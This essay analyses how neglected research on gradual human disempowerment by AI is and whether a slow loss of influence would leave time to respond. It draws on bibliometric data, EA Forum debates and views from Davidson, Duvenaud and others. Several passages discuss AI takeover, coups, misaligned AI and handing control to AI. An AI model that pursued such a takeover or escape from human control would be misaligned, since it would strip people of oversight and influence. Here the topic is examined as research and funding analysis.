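Ideas can also spread when researchers who study bias work with researchers who study the loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such collaboration in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched keywords for safety or ethics, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. By their keywords, 2,874 of these were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 (9.5 percent) about both.

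They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, both authors came from the same side, safety or ethics. Among all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

The overall figure of 83.1 percent for collaborations within one side probably makes the gap look wider than it is. It seems to leave out people who have published on both sides, and they make up 51 percent of authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller report that safety authors collaborate with their own side 73.5 percent of the time and ethics authors 68.2 percent. For every 100 collaborations between a safety author and an ethics author, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations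 within one side, which gives exactly 83.1 percent without counting anyone who has published on both.

The claim that only a few people hold the two communities together is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the two sides. The figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the communities.

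The study shows that the communities are partly separate, which is only indirect evidence about s. People can read work by researchers they never write with, and Roytburg and Miller say that their method would miss that kind of influence. The lawyer's rule would also protect people from a cruel policy even if she had never heard of AI safety. Separation matters more when the help depends on somebody adapting an idea, such as turning a method for auditing a hiring program into a way to check whether officials can still overrule an automated ministry.

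The places such ideas would most likely come from are small. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyzed 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics. The ethics conferences, the main venues for research on fairness, accountability and auditing, accounted for 2.5 percent of them, or roughly 1,700 papers in six years.

### When the neglected field was AI safety

EA researchers had already argued in 2020 about spillover into AI safety, a cause they favored. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a Forum essay, objected to the usual claim that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety, because that count left out academics whose ordinary research might help. The essay listed several such fields, including "(Parts of) algorithmic fairness."

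It estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and it gave a formula for the share of their work that might help to make very advanced AI safe:

relevant share = (capabilities work × overlap with short-term safety × overlap with long-term safety) + (short-term safety work × overlap with long-term safety)

Here is an example with invented percentages. Of 90,000 academics, 90 percent work on making AI more capable, and 2 percent of that work also makes current systems safer. Another 2 percent of the academics work directly on the safety of current systems. If a tenth of all this short-term safety work helps in the long term, the relevant share is 0.38 percent of the academics, or 342 people. The essay discounted academic work by 80 percent because the academics aren't aiming at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 68 people, nearly as many as EA counted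 in the whole field. If only a hundredth of short-term safety work helps in the long term, the 68 people become 7.

Buck Shlegeris, a commenter, gave the essay about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment needed focused attention, and that people working on other problems would rarely solve its core problems by accident. He guessed that EA researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. The essay listed nine useful academic contributions over two decades, and he named two by EA researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more important to him.

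His guess allows a rough comparison with disempowerment. If 100 people did 70 percent of the valuable work, academics contributed as much as another 43 people would have. Divided among 90,000 academics, that is a spillover rate of about 0.05 percent. At that rate, the hypothetical $495 million would add only about $240,000 to the $5 million spent directly on disempowerment. But most of the 90,000 weren't studying any kind of harm. If all the help came from the 1,800 in the example who worked directly on the safety of current systems, the rate would be 2.4 percent, and the $495 million would add about $12 million. The spillover rate, like the headcount, depends on which academics are included.

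Another commenter replied that it would be weird to say animal welfare isn't neglected because a huge academic field studies animals, even though some of its findings are relevant. He added that one could say something similar about almost any cause. The essay concluded that its estimate probably shouldn't change the priority of AI safety.

### Was the standard the same?

By the animal welfare standard, neither an economist who measures wages nor a statistician who corrects a benefits program is working on structural disempowerment. Their work might help, but it would belong under solvability, with a steep discount. Finnveden counted this way in 2023 when he looked for work on how AI might derail human deliberation. Karnofsky did the reverse in 2016, when he judged every effect of widespread AI use together in his remaining category.

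A double standard would require two calculations, and Open Philanthropy never published one for the loss of influence, although the boundary appears narrow for the cause EA favored and wide for the causes it left to others. The unevenness began earlier, because AI safety had people who cared enough to define it, defend its boundary and argue over a discount rate in the comments, while almost nobody did the same for the loss of influence.

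Some people in EA took spillover from work on present-day harms seriously, including Muehlhauser in his grantmaking and Vendrov and Nixon in their second row of scores. But they were thinking of benefits to the safety of advanced AI. When Vendrov and Nixon considered human agency, they worried that the spillover might be negative.

Those who want a separate category for disempowerment have to follow the same rule. If they expect unions, courts and competition authorities to help a great deal, they can't judge neglectedness by counting only researchers who use the term, because that help would make the problem less neglected than it looks.

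A funder could estimate s fairly cheaply by taking 100 recent grants for work on bias, jobs and platforms and asking reviewers how much each would still help if everyone had a secure income and software treated everyone fairly. In the economists' book, perhaps one chapter in sixteen (6 percent) clearly passes this test, and a book about transformative AI should contain more such work than labor economics as a whole. If s were 3 percent for the hypothetical field, the next dollar of direct work would be worth about 25 times what the lumped count implies at equal stakes. Disempowerment would then need to account for only 4 percent of the total stakes to justify separate funding.

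## Would a gradual loss of influence leave time to respond?

A field with $5 million a year looks neglected today, but it may not stay that small. Karnofsky had three reasons in 2016 for giving low priority to harms from the widespread use of AI. One was neglectedness, and another was that the harms would probably leave time to respond. Knowing exactly how few people were studying lost influence would have corrected only his judgement about neglect. He could still have decided to wait, expecting others to join them once the damage began to show.

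### Counting effort that doesn't exist yet

The work that will get done without a donor includes everything done over the next decade, not just this year, and that covers the future AI labor Finnveden considered. Suppose only five philosophers now study how to compare infinite amounts of good, so the subject looks extremely neglected. If AI systems can do thousands of years' worth of philosophy in 2035, and nobody needs the answer before then, a sixth philosopher would add very little.

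The same reasoning could weaken the case for working on disempowerment. As an invented example, suppose spending starts at $5 million in the first year, returns are logarithmic, and what matters is the total useful work done over ten years.

| What happens over the ten years | Useful work, in first-year dollars | Value of one more dollar today |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at $5 million a year | $50 million | 1 |
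| Spending doubles every year | $5.1 billion | About 1/100 |
| Spending doubles every year, but each dollar achieves 30 percent less than the year before | $349 million | About 1/7 |
| Spending doubles every year, but each dollar achieves half as much as the year before | $50 million | 1 |

In the second row, the later money makes today's dollar about a hundred times less valuable, which lowers the problem's score by 4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. In the last row the same money arrives, but each doubling of the budget only offsets a halving of what a dollar can do. So one has to show that interest in disempowerment will grow faster than people's means of doing something about it shrink, not just that it will grow.

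Future AI labor can't replace present work if the problem has a deadline before that labor is available, or if people must solve it before AI reaches some level of ability. It also won't help if AI systems are bad at the task, if people don't trust them with it, or if nobody assigns them to it. Structural disempowerment may meet several of these conditions. The deadline could be when a government no longer needs its citizens' work, and the organizations with the most AI labor may not want to use it to give influence back.

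### Why waiting might work

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a detailed case for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Like Karnofsky, he expects a slow change to leave time for a response, whereas resistance to an AI takeover or a coup may come too late. He adds that people could use powerful AI to work on the problem, and that in the most extreme case everyone loses influence and so has a strong incentive to fix it.

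Davidson doubts that the loss of influence would get that far. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, each could have a truthful AI adviser warning of disaster. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which would give each a reason to keep an agreement.

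He readily accepts that ordinary citizens might lose most of their influence while a small elite kept its own, though he classes that as a concentration of power. This weakens his point about incentives. Everyone would want a remedy if everyone were losing influence, but in the version he finds more plausible, the elite benefits and is best placed to block one.

Much also depends on whether keeping people in charge lowers a country's output once or slows its growth every year. A country that gives up 10 percent of its output once can stay at 90 percent of the size of a rival that was the same size. If it instead grows at 3 percent a year while its rival grows at 5 percent, it falls to half the rival's size in about 36 years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. If AI raised those growth rates to 20 and 40 percent, the same decline could still be called gradual, but it would take only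 four and a half years.

### Why the early stages could look like success

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about incentives implies that people would be losing their usual means of response, such as strikes, votes, taxes on wages and public debate. All of these could still formally exist after they had stopped working well.

The warning signs may also look like successes. 80,000 Hours, summarizing the argument, describes a financial firm whose AI traders beat human ones, and politicians who win elections with AI advisers. "These initial adopters don't experience disempowerment — they experience success," which encourages competitors to copy them. Later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price collapse.

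David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that the short run probably looks really good for the average person and that competition with machines for land or power comes only later. In the meantime, he expects every politician to promise to protect jobs but thinks they won't have "viable policy levers" to slow automation. Voters would then be frustrated at each election and unable to vote for what they want.

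Wiblin raised the opposite possibility, that unemployed people with AI assistants would have more time and ability to make trouble than ever. Duvenaud answered that this would lead governments to crack down, because a state couldn't tolerate today's level of civil disobedience if 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing else to do. He may be right, but he assumes the government would win, and it might lose in the early years, when it still needs soldiers and taxpayers.

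In the comments on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors pointed out that the British tax office still collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a lot of say over such revenue and could spend it, but the present king can't, so his formal power no longer gives him real power. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power through a subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The objection supports Davidson on timing, because an open struggle is easy to notice, although these kings noticed it and still lost.

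### A fresh application of the method

Cody Fenwick's profile of gradual disempowerment for 80,000 Hours was out by early April 2025, within about three months of the paper. 80,000 Hours labels the profile's depth "exploratory" and lists the problem under "emerging priorities," while it lists extreme power concentration as a core problem. It calls gradual disempowerment potentially very important but puts no numbers on its scale, solvability or neglectedness. It wants more people to study the problem and thinks some should probably focus on it.

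The profile gives four reasons someone might not find the problem pressing, and none of them is that too many people already work on it. The first is that if humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI will help it deal with this one. Raymond Douglas, another co-author, includes a similar objection in a May 2025 list of research projects. The objection is that humanity will naturally have incentives to solve the problem, so it doesn't deserve effort that could go to other existential risks. He would like someone to work out the best version of that argument.

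In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called help from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons why it might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they might before a world war. Governments also may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, since it could help them organize an effective protest or a coup. Citizens might then have only "hobbled civilian versions" while officials had systems that did whatever they said. Good advice for everyone would strongly protect citizens' political influence, but governments would first have to allow it.

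Another possibility is that AI systems that aren't scheming against people are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as all humans losing their influence even though researchers have solved alignment. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper similarly expects power to become concentrated among humans, or in plainly misaligned AI, before everyone loses it.

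The authors answered Davidson's economic argument by questioning what ownership would be worth, since property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she may starve if nobody will pay for her work. One reply also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their AI advisers. A commenter responded that such rules would hold back AI investors at least as much as human ones. That seems right, so the rules help explain why most people could lose influence but not why everyone would.

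Davidson tried to construct his own best version of the paper's argument and found it "more convincing than I expected." In his scenario, people start to treat warnings about lost influence as attacks on their status and choose AI systems that play the warnings down. He still thought changes that large were unlikely.

Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. He puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, where doom means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. His figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's guess or Critch's 50 percent, because it includes fast takeovers. He thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a quicker seizure of power. If he is right, gradual disempowerment matters partly because it leaves people less able to resist the faster loss that follows. *New 80k problem profile*, a Forum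 post by the writer of 80,000 Hours' profile on power concentration, lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things she wishes people understood better.

Neglectedness can still matter under Davidson's ratio. If total disempowerment is a tenth as likely as an AI takeover and equally bad, it has a tenth of the scale. Under the logarithmic rule, an additional worker would then do as much good in either field if the problems were equally solvable and the disempowerment field had a tenth as many people. With about 1,000 people working on alignment and control, the break-even point would be about 100 people working on disempowerment.

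But the fields may not be equally solvable, which is the third doubt in the profile. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, knows of no good proposed solutions and describes all the known options as horrible. Duvenaud considers the problem even more underfunded than research on loss of control, relative to what it needs, but "way harder to make progress on." He also calls it less neglected in one sense, because it requires better institutions and nobody is against those. (What he considers neglected is designing them with AI as a tool, and for stakes this high.)

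Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government choosing to support them each year, though a later government could still confiscate the investments. Like a tax on AI use, such a law would probably be easier to pass while the state still needed its citizens.

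The last doubt is that losing control might be fine. Benevolent AI could run society better than people do, and Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that really was aligned. Duvenaud answers that people should keep the decision for themselves, because they could still choose such a future later. If he thought a future shaped by competition among AI systems was valuable in itself, he would lower his estimate of the chance of doom to 5 or 10 percent. Most of his pessimism therefore comes from his view of which futures are worth having, and a funder with different values could accept his forecast and still give the problem a far lower score.

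### Are the early effects measurable?

People can respond to a slow problem as it grows only if someone can measure the growth. Labor statistics are the obvious place to look, but so far their signals conflict. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports a 2026 finding by Ramp and Revelio Labs that firms using AI heavily increased their headcount by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. The increase included early-career jobs. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard replied that the evidence can't show whether AI led firms to hire or whether firms that were already growing bought AI along with everything else. The heavy users may also be taking customers, and therefore jobs, from their competitors.

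Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace over 9 percent of American workers during a ten-year transition. The two figures are compatible, since one describes particular firms so far and the other is a forecast for the whole economy. But they don't provide the clear evidence a government might want before acting.

Headcount is also a poor measure of employees' leverage. The insurer could hire forty salespeople after its software took over the claims, and its employment figures would look healthy even though no employee could stop a claim from being settled.

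Windfall Trust thinks hiring and participation in the labor force may give an earlier warning than unemployment. When an insurer stops recruiting clerks, some of the people it would have hired settle for part-time work or never enter the workforce, so the unemployment rate doesn't count them. This matters because Anthropic's proposed economic policy framework for the United States ties its measures to unemployment. At around 5 percent, the current level, it recommends investment accounts, wage insurance and training. At 10 percent, it would add longer and more generous unemployment insurance. The government would build something like a universal basic income and shift taxes from labor to consumption, capital gains and the use of AI only if unemployment exceeded its historical peaks.

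That order makes sense for replacing lost income, because the largest payments arrive when the most people need them. But it seems backwards for preserving influence, because the biggest change in the relationship between citizens and the state would come when workers had the least bargaining power. A lagging indicator would delay that change further. The investment accounts in the first stage are a partial exception, since people would own something before they lost their wages. Anthropic also says it would support slowing AI development if workers were displaced faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every firm.

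There has been a response, if proposals, public statements and the new research funds count as one. Most of it concerns income, and the proposals won't protect anyone until governments adopt them. It is also unclear how much time is left. Tom Cunningham of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and his colleagues estimate that AI still contributes less to AI research than self-sustaining acceleration would require, but that its contribution is rising.

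### What would favor each side

Some of this disagreement should become easier to settle as AI spreads. These are four things one could watch:

| What to watch | Would favor waiting | Would favor acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages as a share of government revenue | Lasting protections take effect while the share is still high | The share falls first |
| Promises to keep people in charge of important decisions | Winning candidates carry them out | Winning candidates drop them, citing foreign competition |
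| AI help for citizens' groups | People can use the best systems to organize against a policy | Governments or companies restrict that use |
| Strikes at heavily automated firms | Employers still make concessions | Employers carry on without the strikers |

The first row needs some care because wage taxes could supply a smaller share of revenue if the population is aging or a government has cut them. The word "lasting" also matters, because benefits that a later government could simply stop paying wouldn't count.

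Waiting for the results is also risky. If the tax share falls before protections are in place, a funder who waited learns that she was wrong when her help is least useful. A funder who acted early has wasted some money if the protections come first. This difference is a reason to fund good indicators soon, though it doesn't prove that the problem deserves a large budget. Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud and others are training a language model only on text from before about 1930 to test how well it can predict later headlines. If the method works on the past, they hope to use a current model to forecast the 2030s.

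Some of the other work can probably wait. Douglas's best guess is that answering the deepest theoretical question, how a civilization and its members can keep each other's aims aligned, will require help from future aligned AI, though he thinks trying in advance can't hurt. But he calls rules that slow the handover to AI "pretty crucial in the short term," even though he expects them to fail in the long term. Somebody has to work out which rules are feasible before governments can pass them.
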